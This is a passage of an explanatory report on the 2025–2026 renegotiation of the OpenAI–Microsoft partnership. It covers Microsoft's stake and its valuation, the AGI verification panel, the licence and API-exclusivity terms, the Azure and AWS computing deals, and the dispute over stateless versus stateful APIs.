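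Siegler thought Microsoft should not want too large a stake, because a holding near 49% would attract scrutiny from competition regulators. He had guessed the previous October that the stake would be 33%.

A smaller dispute concerned Windsurf, a start-up making AI tools for programmers, which OpenAI planned to buy for $3 billion. Microsoft owned GitHub Copilot, which competed with Windsurf, and its licence under the 2023 contract covered any technology that OpenAI acquired. OpenAI wanted an exception so that it would not have to share Windsurf's technology with a direct competitor. Axios reports that OpenAI also suggested both companies might avoid trouble with regulators if Microsoft, which already owned GitHub, did not get Windsurf's technology.

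OpenAI had a reasonable argument, since a licence that extends automatically to every acquisition makes acquisitions much less valuable. But it had agreed to that licence two years earlier and had received $10 billion under the same contract, so Microsoft could fairly expect something in return for an exception. The Windsurf purchase later fell through, which ended the dispute over it but left open the broader question of what Microsoft could use.

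The AGI clause was harder to settle. The Decoder reports that Microsoft wanted guaranteed access to OpenAI's technology even after OpenAI achieved AGI. This made the size of Microsoft's stake harder to agree on, because a third of the shares would let it profit from an AGI system that OpenAI sold, but it would still need a licence to use that system in its own products.

Axios reported that the companies were also still negotiating how much computing OpenAI would buy from Microsoft. OpenAI's deals with CoreWeave and Google strengthened its position on that point because it could now credibly threaten to spend the money elsewhere.

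### Two threats

OpenAI's executives reportedly called the antitrust complaint their "nuclear option". They discussed asking federal regulators to review the contract's terms while running a public campaign. The idea had some substance because the FTC was already conducting a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft, and OpenAI could have described from the inside how API exclusivity kept its models off rival clouds.

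However, the threat was a weak way to get the restructuring done by December. The CMA had needed 15 months to decide that it had no power to review the partnership, and an American inquiry was unlikely to be much quicker. OpenAI would also have had to publicly attack the company whose agreement it needed. Axios pointed out that OpenAI itself could come under closer government scrutiny. But the threat could embarrass Microsoft and perhaps encourage it to compromise. Siegler took it as an attempt to get Microsoft to negotiate, which is the most likely explanation.

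Two days later, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was prepared to walk away from the talks and keep the existing contract, collecting revenue until 2030, as Siegler notes in an update to his article. This was the stronger threat, because Microsoft could carry it out by doing nothing. Its licence, API exclusivity and revenue share would continue, while OpenAI would miss SoftBank's deadline.

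Walking away would still have been risky for Microsoft. It owned a large claim on OpenAI's future profits, and OpenAI would be less likely to make any if it could not pay for computing. The existing contract also ended in 2030, with the AGI clause in force until then. Each company had been preparing to operate without the other. Microsoft had hired its own AI leaders, including Mustafa Suleyman, and had added Grok, a model from Musk's company xAI, to Azure. But neither company was ready to rely on those preparations. In a joint statement that June, they said they were "optimistic we will continue to build together for years to come".

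### What was OpenAI worth?

To replace Microsoft's claim on profits with a percentage of the shares, the companies had to consider what OpenAI as a whole was worth. According to court filings that GeekWire examined, Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued it at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion.

Microsoft had an interest in arguing for a low valuation of OpenAI, even though it was being paid in OpenAI shares. It was exchanging a capped claim for those shares, and the lower the valuation, the larger the part of OpenAI that claim would absorb. A low valuation therefore let Microsoft demand a larger percentage of the company.

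If both sides had agreed that Microsoft's existing claim was worth $60 billion, a figure used here only for illustration, the stake replacing it would have been $60 billion divided by OpenAI's valuation. The second column below shows that stake, and the third shows the value of the 32.5% stake that the companies eventually put in writing.

| Valuation of OpenAI | Stake worth $60 billion | Value of a 32.5% stake |
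|---|---|---|
| $122 billion (Morgan Stanley, low) | 49% | $40 billion |
| $177 billion (Morgan Stanley, high) | 34% | $58 billion |
| $353 billion (Goldman Sachs) | 17% | $115 billion |

Microsoft's stake could therefore range from about a sixth of the company to almost half, depending on the valuation used. The valuation also affected how generous an offer looked. Using Goldman's figure, OpenAI could argue that a 32.5% stake was worth more than the $92 billion Microsoft had originally hoped to receive, and that Microsoft would get it immediately. Using Morgan Stanley's figures, Microsoft could reply that the same stake was worth less than two-thirds of the $92 billion.

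The real problem was harder than the example, because the value of Microsoft's claim also depended on how much profit OpenAI would make. Both banks worked for clients with a stake in the valuation. Goldman's figure was closer to what investors were paying, since Siegler describes OpenAI in June as a $300 billion company. Morgan Stanley could argue that this price was a poor guide to OpenAI's value, because the investors who set it were enthusiastic and the company had never made an annual profit. But those same investors were about to provide most of OpenAI's money.

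### The memorandum of 11 September 2025

On 11 September, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a three-sentence joint statement that they had signed a "non-binding memorandum of understanding" for the next phase of their partnership and were working on a definitive agreement (OpenAI, 2025). They said they remained focused on making AI tools for everyone, but disclosed no terms.

Court filings later showed that the memorandum set Microsoft's stake at 32.5% and gave the companies 45 days, until 26 October, to finish the contract. *OpenAI and Microsoft Seem to Have Settled on a Deal* (Harvey, 2025) reported that OpenAI announced alongside the memorandum that its nonprofit would receive a stake worth more than $100 billion. Under the capped structure, the nonprofit's fixed target had been $6.08 billion, plus any surplus.

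Microsoft's 32.5% stake was nearly the 33% that OpenAI had reportedly proposed in June. OpenAI therefore seems to have got the stake size it wanted, although the June figure came from a single source close to OpenAI's executives. Microsoft may have accepted the percentage in return for better terms on computing or access to technology, which the companies were negotiating at the same time.

Because the memorandum was non-binding, Microsoft could still refuse its consent, and OpenAI had not yet met SoftBank's condition. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft reach an understanding over ongoing contract negotiations* said that the old sticking points were apparently not all resolved, and singled out the AGI clause as an uncertainty. It added that OpenAI now owed Oracle $300 billion for computing and would need to raise an enormous amount of capital. Issuing new shares to raise some of that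 capital would reduce Microsoft's percentage, and by the time the agreement closed in October, the SoftBank round had diluted it from 32.5% to about 27%.

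## The agreement of October 2025

OpenAI and Microsoft announced their final contract on 28 October 2025, two days after the deadline in their September memorandum, and OpenAI completed its recapitalisation the same day. Its business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. Microsoft consented to the recapitalisation, received shares in the new company, and accepted new terms on technology, computing and sales.

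OpenAI and Microsoft published the same one-page summary of the contract, which left several important terms undefined. Nadella and Altman explained some of them in interviews over the following weeks, though not always in the same way.

### Microsoft's stake

Microsoft received about 27% of OpenAI Group, a stake the companies valued at about $135 billion. Microsoft had never before disclosed its percentage, according to the financial newsletter Deep Quarry. The stake's value implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. The Foundation's stake implies the same total, as OpenAI's *Our structure* puts it at 26%, worth about $130 billion. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

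This valuation was well above Goldman Sachs's estimate of $353 billion and nearly three times Morgan Stanley's highest figure. GeekWire reports that Altman defended it in his deposition as the price willing buyers and sellers had agreed on. The memorandum had already fixed Microsoft's percentage, so a higher valuation made its stake worth more without making it larger.

The companies also said that Microsoft's stake was 32.5% before OpenAI's recent funding rounds. It fell to 27% because OpenAI issued new shares to other investors, and Microsoft did not sell any of its own. If there were 100 shares before those rounds, Microsoft had 32.5 of them. For 32.5 shares to be 27% of the company, the total must have risen to about 120.4, so the other investors received about 20.4 shares, or 17% of the enlarged company.

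SoftBank's funding round explains most of this. A $40 billion investment in a company worth $300 billion, including the new money, buys about 13%. SoftBank had not yet paid its last $22.5 billion, although SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) says it had reportedly approved the payment a few days earlier. The companies stated the 27% on an "as-converted diluted basis", which counts all shares that could be issued, so the figure presumably already included the shares SoftBank was about to receive.

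Nadella told investors the next day that Microsoft had "roughly 10Xed" its investment, according to the call transcript published by Microsoft (2025). That is right if the investment is counted as the $13 billion Microsoft had promised. Deep Quarry notes that Microsoft had paid only $11.6 billion by the end of September, which makes the multiple closer to 12. The gain was on paper, based on what other investors were paying for OpenAI's shares. Microsoft also later recorded an accounting gain from the dilution.

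### What Microsoft gave up for uncapped shares

Microsoft's old claim entitled it to a larger part of OpenAI's early profits. Under the terms Siegler described, it would have received 75% of any payouts until it recovered its $13 billion, then 49% until it reached its target redemption amount. Its ordinary shares entitle it to 27% of payouts, with no limit on the total. The table compares the two claims, using the original $92 billion target and ignoring future dilution.

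| Total profits paid out by OpenAI | Microsoft's old claim | A 27% shareholding |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $54 billion | $27 billion |
| $250 billion | $92 billion | $68 billion |
| $500 billion | $92 billion | $135 billion |
| $1 trillion | $92 billion | $270 billion |

The shares would pay as much as Microsoft's target, before any increase, once OpenAI had distributed about $341 billion. Microsoft also gave up the 20% annual increase in its target. If the first increase had already raised the target to $110.4 billion, the shares would pay more only after OpenAI had distributed about $409 billion, and each further increase would have raised that figure.

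Even so, this looks like a good exchange for Microsoft. OpenAI had never made an annual profit, so nobody knew when, or whether, Microsoft would receive any of its $110.4 billion. The shares were already worth $135 billion at the market price, and Microsoft could eventually sell them without waiting for OpenAI to pay out profits. That price is questionable, however, since a 27% stake would have been worth only $48 billion at Morgan Stanley's highest valuation. Microsoft also exchanged a claim to a fixed sum for a stake that shrinks as a percentage whenever OpenAI issues shares to raise capital, as it would need to do many times to pay for its data centres.

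Microsoft had also held a veto over "Major Decisions" under the capped-profit structure. The summary does not mention the veto, so it is unclear whether Microsoft kept a similar right as a shareholder.

The nonprofit gave up far more if OpenAI became very profitable. Under the old structure, it would have received everything left after OpenAI paid all the targets, which totalled about $275 billion before the annual increases. If OpenAI had paid out $1 trillion, that surplus would have been $725 billion, and the nonprofit's own target of about $6 billion would have brought its total to $731 billion. With 26% of the shares, it would receive $260 billion of the same payout.

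In return, the nonprofit received an asset it could use much sooner. OpenAI's chairman wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", and announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society against risks from AI. The nonprofit also received a warrant, which is a right to obtain more shares later. It pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would make the company worth over $5 trillion even if it issued no new shares. The warrant restores a little of the old cap's purpose, because it would reduce the other shareholders' percentages if OpenAI did extraordinarily well. OpenAI did not say how many shares the nonprofit could receive, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the lost surplus the warrant replaces.

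### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charitable assets and could have challenged the recapitalisation. OpenAI's original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It changed the plan after both offices intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware then agreed not to object, as did the California Attorney General (2025) in a memorandum signed on 27 October. Their main conditions were:

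- The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them. It does so through special "Class N" shares, so Microsoft cannot appoint a director with its 27%.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, even one that falls within OpenAI's own risk limits.
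- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the head of that committee, must have no seat on OpenAI Group's board.
- OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to certain changes, including a change of control or of the company's mission.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's Class N shares let it choose the board no matter how few ordinary shares it owns. GeekWire's description of the nonprofit as a minority shareholder "in the company it had once controlled" is therefore misleading.

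The Foundation might not use that power, however. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooked the nonprofit's attempt to do so in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, but that attempt failed within five days, which supports his broader point. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board, so for the first year they would mostly be supervising themselves.

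Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the conversion, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The conditions mostly concern control and safety. As the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in his newsletter Obsolete, the regulators let OpenAI "kill its profit caps", the part of the plan that mattered most to investors.

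### The commercial terms, clause by clause

| Subject | Before | From 28 October 2025 | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's board, with a profit test | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel must verify it | Microsoft |
| Licence to models and products | Through 2030, except AGI | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Microsoft |
| Licence to research methods | Through 2030, except AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Neither, clearly |
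| Consumer hardware | No announced exception | Outside Microsoft's licence | OpenAI |
| AGI research by Microsoft | Restricted until 2030 | Allowed, with limits on the use of OpenAI's technology | Microsoft |
| API exclusivity | Through 2030 | Until AGI or through 2030, except for US national security customers | OpenAI, slightly |
| Products developed with other companies | Some deals needed Microsoft's consent | Allowed for some products, but API products must run on Azure | OpenAI |
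| Open-weight models | No announced permission | Allowed if they meet capability criteria | OpenAI |
| Revenue share | Through 2030 | Until the panel verifies AGI or the term ends, with slower payments | OpenAI |
| New computing capacity | Microsoft had a right of first refusal | No right of first refusal | OpenAI |
| Azure purchases | Earlier commitments of undisclosed size | A further $250 billion | Microsoft |

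Accounts of the agreement often mix up the dates in this table. According to the summary, Microsoft's exclusive licence and API exclusivity last "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", with no other end date. Nadella told investors that these rights and the revenue share would continue "until AGI or through 2030". In a BG2 podcast interview that week, *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella. A Halloween Special*, the host said API exclusivity would end in 2032, and Altman corrected the date to 2030. Only the licence for models and products was to last through 2032. Microsoft could therefore have expected to keep using OpenAI's models in 2031 and 2032, but other companies could have had them too.

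The summary is vaguer about the revenue share, stating only that "payments will be made over a longer period of time". The change favours OpenAI because the company would keep more cash in the years when it was spending most heavily on computing. The companies did not disclose the new schedule or whether OpenAI would still owe the delayed payments if the panel verified AGI first.

OpenAI could now release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, if they met "requisite capability criteria". The summary does not explain these criteria. They probably set an upper limit on capability, because a free copy of OpenAI's best model would have made Microsoft's exclusive rights nearly worthless.

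### Models, methods and hardware

The agreement gave Microsoft different rights to different parts of OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's 2023 licence had covered all of OpenAI's intellectual property except AGI.

Microsoft needs OpenAI's models and products to run its own business. It could put the models into Office or sell them through Azure until the end of 2032, even if OpenAI had reached AGI by then. Models built after AGI would come with "appropriate safety guardrails". The summary does not say who would decide what was appropriate, and a strict enough guardrail could make a model useless to Microsoft.

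Research methods are the confidential techniques OpenAI uses to develop its models. The category also includes models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use. Microsoft would lose access to all of these when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

Some technical material counts as neither a finished product nor research, and Microsoft kept its rights to that too. It includes:

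- the architecture, or design, of a model's neural network;
- the weights, the numbers that the network learns in training;
- the code for running a model and for fine-tuning it, which means adapting it to a particular task;
- the hardware and software designs for data centres.

With these, Microsoft could run an OpenAI model without OpenAI's help and adapt it to its own products. Training a better successor would be harder without the research methods. That would matter most after AGI, when OpenAI could keep its strongest model for internal use and Microsoft would have no right to it. The computing engineer Glenn Lockwood found the published text unclear on the distinction between research and other intellectual property. For example, a new training method may shape the architecture and the fine-tuning code, and the summary gives no rule for separating the method from either.

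Consumer hardware was the only complete exception to Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. In a November interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Nadella confirmed that Microsoft had the rights to everything else, including all of OpenAI's work on its own chips. The exception did not cover acquired software, which OpenAI had tried to protect in the dispute over Windsurf. Altman told the BG2 podcast that he expected the device business to become "significant and important".

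### The expert panel

Under the 2023 contract, OpenAI's board could decide that the company had reached AGI, subject to the $100 billion profit test. The October agreement required an independent expert panel to verify that decision. The published text leaves the declaration to OpenAI, although GeekWire wrote that the panel would make it. Unless OpenAI declared AGI, the panel would have nothing to verify, and Microsoft could not ask it to assess a system.

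The panel also had less to decide than the board once did. Suppose OpenAI declared AGI in 2028 and the panel agreed:

1. Microsoft would lose its access to new research methods, along with API exclusivity and the exclusivity of its licence.
2. OpenAI's revenue share would end.
3. Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products, including the AGI system if OpenAI released it, until the end of 2032.

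Before the October agreement, Microsoft would have had no licence to the AGI system. Gaining one was a large benefit to Microsoft, and it would have weakened any threat by OpenAI to declare AGI during negotiations.

OpenAI still had a strong financial reason to want a declaration of AGI. At a 20% revenue share, it would owe Microsoft $4 billion a year on annual sales of $20 billion. As soon as the panel agreed, OpenAI could stop those payments and sell its API on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft had an equally strong reason to oppose one, so it was sensible to give the decision to outsiders.

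But the companies did not say who would choose the experts, how many there would be, or what definition of AGI they would apply. If it was the one in OpenAI's charter, the experts would have had as much trouble applying it as the board would have. The summary does not mention the profit test either. BG2's host described the panel as a jury that the companies would select, and said it would have to decide fairly quickly. Altman and Nadella neither corrected him nor added details, and Altman said only that having a process was "a good thing".

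### Microsoft's own work on AGI

Microsoft had previously accepted limits until 2030 on developing AGI by itself. The new agreement allowed it to develop AGI alone or with other companies, including OpenAI's competitors. Nadella told Patel that this let Microsoft "be very, very clear" that it was building its own superintelligence team.

Under the one remaining limit, Microsoft's models would be "subject to compute thresholds" if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it. These thresholds, based on the amount of computing used, probably stopped Microsoft from using OpenAI's methods to train a model above a certain size. The summary does not say what would happen if Microsoft crossed a threshold. It also gives no number, saying only that the thresholds were much larger than the systems that trained the leading models of the time.

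The thresholds were unlikely to restrict Microsoft soon. Nadella said Microsoft had trained one of its first text models on only about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, and that he did not want to use computing power to duplicate what OpenAI had already built. They would start to matter if Microsoft tried to overtake OpenAI. It might then be hard to establish whether a new Microsoft model used OpenAI's intellectual property, because Microsoft had a right to see OpenAI's research methods and to place up to 20 of its staff at OpenAI.

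### API products and other products

OpenAI could now develop some products jointly with other companies. Any resulting API products had to run on Azure, while other products could run on any cloud.

A bank whose software calls GPT-5 is using an API product, and it still could not buy that product from Amazon or Google. People use ChatGPT directly, so it is not an API product, and OpenAI could run it in any company's data centres, including Oracle's.

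The agreement let OpenAI provide API access to US national security customers on any cloud. An intelligence agency that kept its classified files with Amazon, for example, could use OpenAI's models without moving the files to Azure. This was the first exception to API exclusivity, though a small one, since all other government and private customers still had to use Azure.

Some products, such as AI agents, are harder to classify. Altman told the BG2 podcast that Azure would have exclusive rights to "stateless APIs" and that OpenAI would distribute "everything else" elsewhere. A stateless API keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the customer's software has to resend the earlier conversation each time. An agent that works on a task for several days has to keep a record of what it has done, so by Altman's description OpenAI could sell it on Amazon's cloud.

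Nadella described a wider right in Patel's interview. Asked about a case in which Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, trained a model with OpenAI and ran it on Amazon's cloud, he answered that "any custom agreement like that" would have to use Azure. He said the same of a joint product that did keep information between requests.

The published text does not define an API product or contain the word "stateless", so it does not settle whether Altman's or Nadella's version is correct. Altman's version would have left OpenAI free to sell many of the AI agents that businesses were starting to want. Under Nadella's, almost anything OpenAI built with another company for business use would bring revenue to Azure. Each man had reason to define API products in a way that suited his own company, and the definition was in dispute within months, once OpenAI began to make products with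 Amazon.

### The $250 billion Azure commitment

OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. The commitment was about 19 times what Microsoft had promised to invest in OpenAI and equal to about 15 months of revenue for Microsoft's entire cloud business, which took in $49.1 billion between July and September. Hood had predicted in 2019 that Azure would earn Microsoft more than its investment if OpenAI succeeded, and this contract made that much more likely.

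The companies did not say how long OpenAI had to spend the $250 billion. Over five years it would come to $50 billion a year, and over ten years to $25 billion, both more than OpenAI's revenue in 2025. BG2's host put that revenue at $13 billion and OpenAI's total computing commitments at $1.4 trillion, and asked how the company could pay for them. Altman replied that revenue was well above $13 billion and growing steeply, but acknowledged, "We might screw it up." Nadella said OpenAI had beaten every business plan it had shown him.

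The commitment also made Microsoft more dependent on one customer. Commercial customers had already contracted to pay Microsoft $392 billion, and Hood said this did not yet include the new $250 billion. Adding it would bring the total to $642 billion, of which OpenAI would owe at least 39%. Yet Nadella explained the loss of the right of first refusal by saying that Microsoft "didn't want to just be a hoster for one company". He wanted Azure to serve many customers, who would also buy databases and storage, and did not want to fill Microsoft's data centres with a single generation of chips that would soon be out of date.

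These positions can be reconciled because a right of first refusal is valuable only to a supplier that can fill the order. Nadella told BG2 that Microsoft had chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power, so it would have had to turn down much of OpenAI's new demand. By exchanging the right for a firm commitment, Microsoft secured as much of OpenAI's business as it wanted and left the rest, along with the cost of building for it, to other companies.

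One of Nadella's interviewers on Patel's podcast argued that Microsoft had made Oracle a competitor by refusing the work, and forecast that Oracle's data centre business would grow from a fifth of the size of Microsoft's to larger than Microsoft's by the end of 2027. Nadella replied that he was planning for the next 50 years rather than the next five, and that Microsoft was itself renting capacity from Oracle.

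## Deals with each other's rivals, November 2025 to April 2026

On 3 November 2025, six days after Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon Web Services (AWS) over seven years. Nine years earlier, OpenAI had moved from Amazon to Microsoft's Azure for a $50 million discount.

OpenAI's seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon covered hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs, and OpenAI planned to have all of that capacity in place before the end of 2026 (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI could also add tens of millions of ordinary processors for running AI agents. Axios' *OpenAI, Amazon strike 7-year, $38 billion deal* (2025) described the $38 billion as a minimum. That amount was about $5.4 billion a year if spread evenly over the contract, and 15% of what OpenAI had just promised to spend on Azure.

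This contract raised no problem with Microsoft because OpenAI was only renting machines, whereas API exclusivity restricted what Amazon could sell. Thousands of customers already used OpenAI's open-weight models on Bedrock, the AWS service through which business software calls models from many developers. But OpenAI's strongest models were available only through its API, which had to run on Azure.

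### Amazon's $50 billion

On 29 January 2026 Bloomberg's *Amazon in Talks to Invest $50 Billion in OpenAI, Expand Ties* (2026) revealed that a much larger deal was under discussion. The companies signed it on 27 February. Many headlines called it a "$50 billion cloud deal", but as BTW Media points out, the $50 billion was Amazon's investment in OpenAI. The cloud purchases were separate, and OpenAI would pay for those:

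| Term | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| First investment | $15 billion, due on 31 March 2026 | Amazon |
| Second investment | $35 billion, if certain conditions are met by the end of 2028 | Amazon |
| Cloud purchases | $100 billion over eight years, on top of the $38 billion | OpenAI |

The purchases included about 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who had an interest in promoting the chip, said Trainium gave OpenAI 30% to 40% better performance for the price.

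Amazon can make the second investment at any time. But according to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), it must buy all the remaining shares if OpenAI meets certain milestones or lists its shares on an American stock exchange. The price is the same as for the first investment, so Amazon would gain if OpenAI's value rose before it bought the rest. The obligation ends if neither happens by 31 December 2028.

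Amazon redacted the milestones from its filing, and some journalists guessed that one of them was reaching AGI. GeekWire thought Altman had signalled otherwise when he said that OpenAI was not making new deals that stopped when it reached AGI. His answer does not quite settle the matter, because the deal could require Amazon to make a payment when OpenAI reaches AGI without ending at that point.

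The investment was part of a $110 billion funding round that valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money. SoftBank and Nvidia promised $30 billion each. Microsoft had not joined the round when it was announced but reportedly still had the option. Amazon's full $50 billion was almost four times what Microsoft had committed, but it would buy about 6% of a company worth $840 billion, compared with Microsoft's 27% stake.

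Amazon was investing in OpenAI, which had promised to spend much more with Amazon than the amount of the investment. The FTC's staff had called this pattern "circular spending". When the interviewer raised it in CNBC's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2026), Altman replied that such deals helped to finance data centres ahead of demand, and that they made sense only if new revenue came in from customers. Jassy said he saw the investment and the cloud contract as different things, because OpenAI would not use Trainium unless it was a good product.

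Altman's answer is reasonable, but the risk was that OpenAI had to find the customers. Jassy's is harder to accept. The companies signed a third contract on the same day, a joint collaboration agreement for selling services that use OpenAI's models on AWS. GeekWire found that if this agreement ends, so does Amazon's obligation to invest the remaining $35 billion. A great deal of OpenAI's funding therefore depended on Amazon's ability to sell those services, which Microsoft's API exclusivity might prevent.

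### What Amazon would sell

OpenAI (2026) announced two services for Amazon's business customers. Frontier is OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents that work across a company's systems. AWS became its "exclusive third-party cloud distribution provider", so OpenAI could still sell Frontier itself, but no other cloud company could. The second service, the Stateful Runtime Environment, was a joint product for running agents on Bedrock, which the companies expected to launch within a few months.

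The October agreement let OpenAI develop products with other companies, but any API products among them had to run on Azure. Whether Amazon could host the new runtime therefore depended on whether the runtime counted as an API product. The companies based their answer on the difference between stateless services and stateful ones, which keep a memory between requests.

Suppose a shop uses an OpenAI model to handle refunds. A customer writes that a $400 lamp arrived broken, and the shop's rules require a manager to approve any refund above $200.

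| Stage | Through a stateless API | Through a stateful service |
|---|---|---|
| The customer complains | The shop's software sends the complaint and the refund rules to the model, which asks for the order record | The shop's software hands the complaint to an agent that already has the rules and permission to read orders |
| Checking the order | The software finds the record and sends a second request, repeating everything in the first | The service finds the record and adds it to the agent's memory |
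| Waiting for the manager | The software stores the whole case, because the model keeps nothing | The service stores the case and pauses |
| The manager approves | The software sends a third request with the full history, then pays the refund | The service resumes the case and pays the refund |

The customer gets the same $400 either way, but with the stateless API, the shop's programmers have to write the software that stores the case and restarts it. OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) lists the work this involves: storing the agent's progress, calling other software, recovering from errors, and safely resuming long tasks. The runtime would do all of this, which is an advantage for a business that wants agents but has few programmers to spare.

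But the model has no memory of its own in either case. Even an ordinary chatbot reprocesses the whole conversation each time the user adds a question, as 3DTested explains. The runtime would probably do something similar, sending the model a fresh request at each stage with the relevant history attached. These requests would look very much like stateless calls, even though the shop would be using a stateful service.

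If API exclusivity applied only to the service the shop bought, Amazon could host everything. If it also applied to the calls inside that service, Amazon could still store the case and pay the refund, but each request for the agent's next step would have to go to Azure.

### The joint statement of 27 February

On the day of the Amazon deal, OpenAI and Microsoft published a joint statement explaining how it fitted with their own partnership (Microsoft, 2026). They said that nothing in the October agreement had changed and that Microsoft remained the exclusive cloud provider of "stateless APIs". They also said that Microsoft had always expected collaborations like the one with Amazon and was "excited to see what they build together".

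However, the companies had changed their wording. The October summary had referred to "API products", which Altman and Nadella then defined differently from each other. The joint statement adopted Altman's narrower definition, so OpenAI appears to have won the argument, at least in public.

In return, any stateless API calls to OpenAI's models that resulted from a collaboration between OpenAI and a third party, "including Amazon", would run on Azure. Read literally, this could cover every call the runtime made to a model, in which case Amazon would store the runtime's memory while the model ran on Azure.

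OpenAI and Amazon clearly intended the runtime to do more than store data. OpenAI wrote that it would run "natively" in Bedrock and that the new Trainium capacity would help meet demand for it. That capacity was 2 gigawatts of AI chips, far more than storing refund cases would require. The two announcements are compatible only if a call made inside the runtime does not count as a stateless API call, and the companies did not say whether it does.

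The companies' statements about Frontier were also unclear. OpenAI and Microsoft said that it would "continue to be hosted on Azure", but OpenAI's announcement with Amazon listed Frontier among the services that Trainium would support. GeekWire interpreted this to mean that Amazon would sell Frontier while Microsoft ran it. Microsoft would then have been in the odd position of hosting a product that only OpenAI and Amazon, Microsoft's largest competitor, could sell. OpenAI may instead have planned to keep Frontier itself on Azure and run some customers' agents on Amazon's machines.

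Altman told CNBC that OpenAI still had "a long, stateless API exclusivity with Microsoft", and compared it to the new partnership with Amazon on stateful services. The interviewer asked twice how long Amazon's exclusivity would last, but neither Altman nor Jassy gave a date.

### The threat to sue

The truce had lasted less than three weeks when, on 18 March, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon. According to Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026), the dispute was about whether OpenAI could offer Frontier through AWS without breaking its agreement with Microsoft. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, which relied on unnamed sources.

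One of those sources, close to Microsoft, told the newspaper, "We know our contract, and we'll sue them if they breach it", according to TechSpot. Microsoft would have struggled to prove in March that the runtime broke the contract, because OpenAI and Amazon had not yet launched it.

Microsoft was more polite on the record. Carey's *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (2026) reports that a Microsoft spokesperson repeated the joint statement's line about stateless APIs. Business Today's *Microsoft weighs legal action over OpenAI-AWS deal* (2026) adds that the company was confident OpenAI would meet its obligations.

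Amazon seems to have taken the risk seriously. 3DTested, a weak source for this, reports that Amazon told its staff never to say that the runtime "enables access" to ChatGPT or "calls on" it. The instruction would make sense, because a product that gives customers access to OpenAI's models by calling them sounds a lot like an API.

Microsoft had a good argument based on the purpose of the contract. Businesses were starting to move from asking models single questions to using agents, and almost every agent needs a memory. If OpenAI could avoid API exclusivity by adding a memory, Microsoft's exclusive right would soon cover only the simplest and least valuable uses of OpenAI's models.

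Microsoft's argument about the wording was weaker. It had publicly limited its exclusivity to stateless APIs and welcomed the Amazon partnership, so a court would have wanted to know why it was suing over an arrangement that it had "always contemplated". Its best chance was to argue only about the calls inside the runtime, where the joint statement supported its position.

A lawsuit could also have lowered the value of Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI, which was worth about $197 billion at the price Amazon was paying, up from $135 billion in October. If a court had blocked the runtime and the collaboration agreement had ended as a result, OpenAI could have lost $35 billion of Amazon's money.

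Microsoft would earn money even from Amazon's sales, because its revenue share covered OpenAI's income from other clouds. Suppose a shop spends $100 on an agent service and Amazon passes $70 of that to OpenAI, an illustrative figure. At a 20% rate, OpenAI would owe Microsoft $14, and Microsoft would not have to run any machines. If the shop bought a similar service through Azure, Microsoft would keep $80 but would have to pay for the computing. It could also sell the shop databases, storage and other Azure services, so it would usually prefer the Azure sale.

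So the threat was probably more useful to Microsoft than a lawsuit would have been, because it gave Amazon and OpenAI a reason to negotiate before the launch. Microsoft never sued, and the question stopped mattering on 27 April, when OpenAI gained the right to sell all its services on any cloud, as Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported.

### The Dresser memo

Two weeks before that settlement, a memo to staff by OpenAI's new chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, became public. She wrote that the Microsoft partnership had been "foundational to our success" but had "also limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", which she said was Bedrock for many of them. CNBC had viewed the memo, according to Quartz.

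Her complaint was about convenience as much as technology. A company that kept its data on AWS had usually already approved Amazon's security arrangements and negotiated prices with Amazon. It could use Claude, Anthropic's competing model, without leaving Bedrock, but using OpenAI's API took extra work because it had to send requests to Azure.

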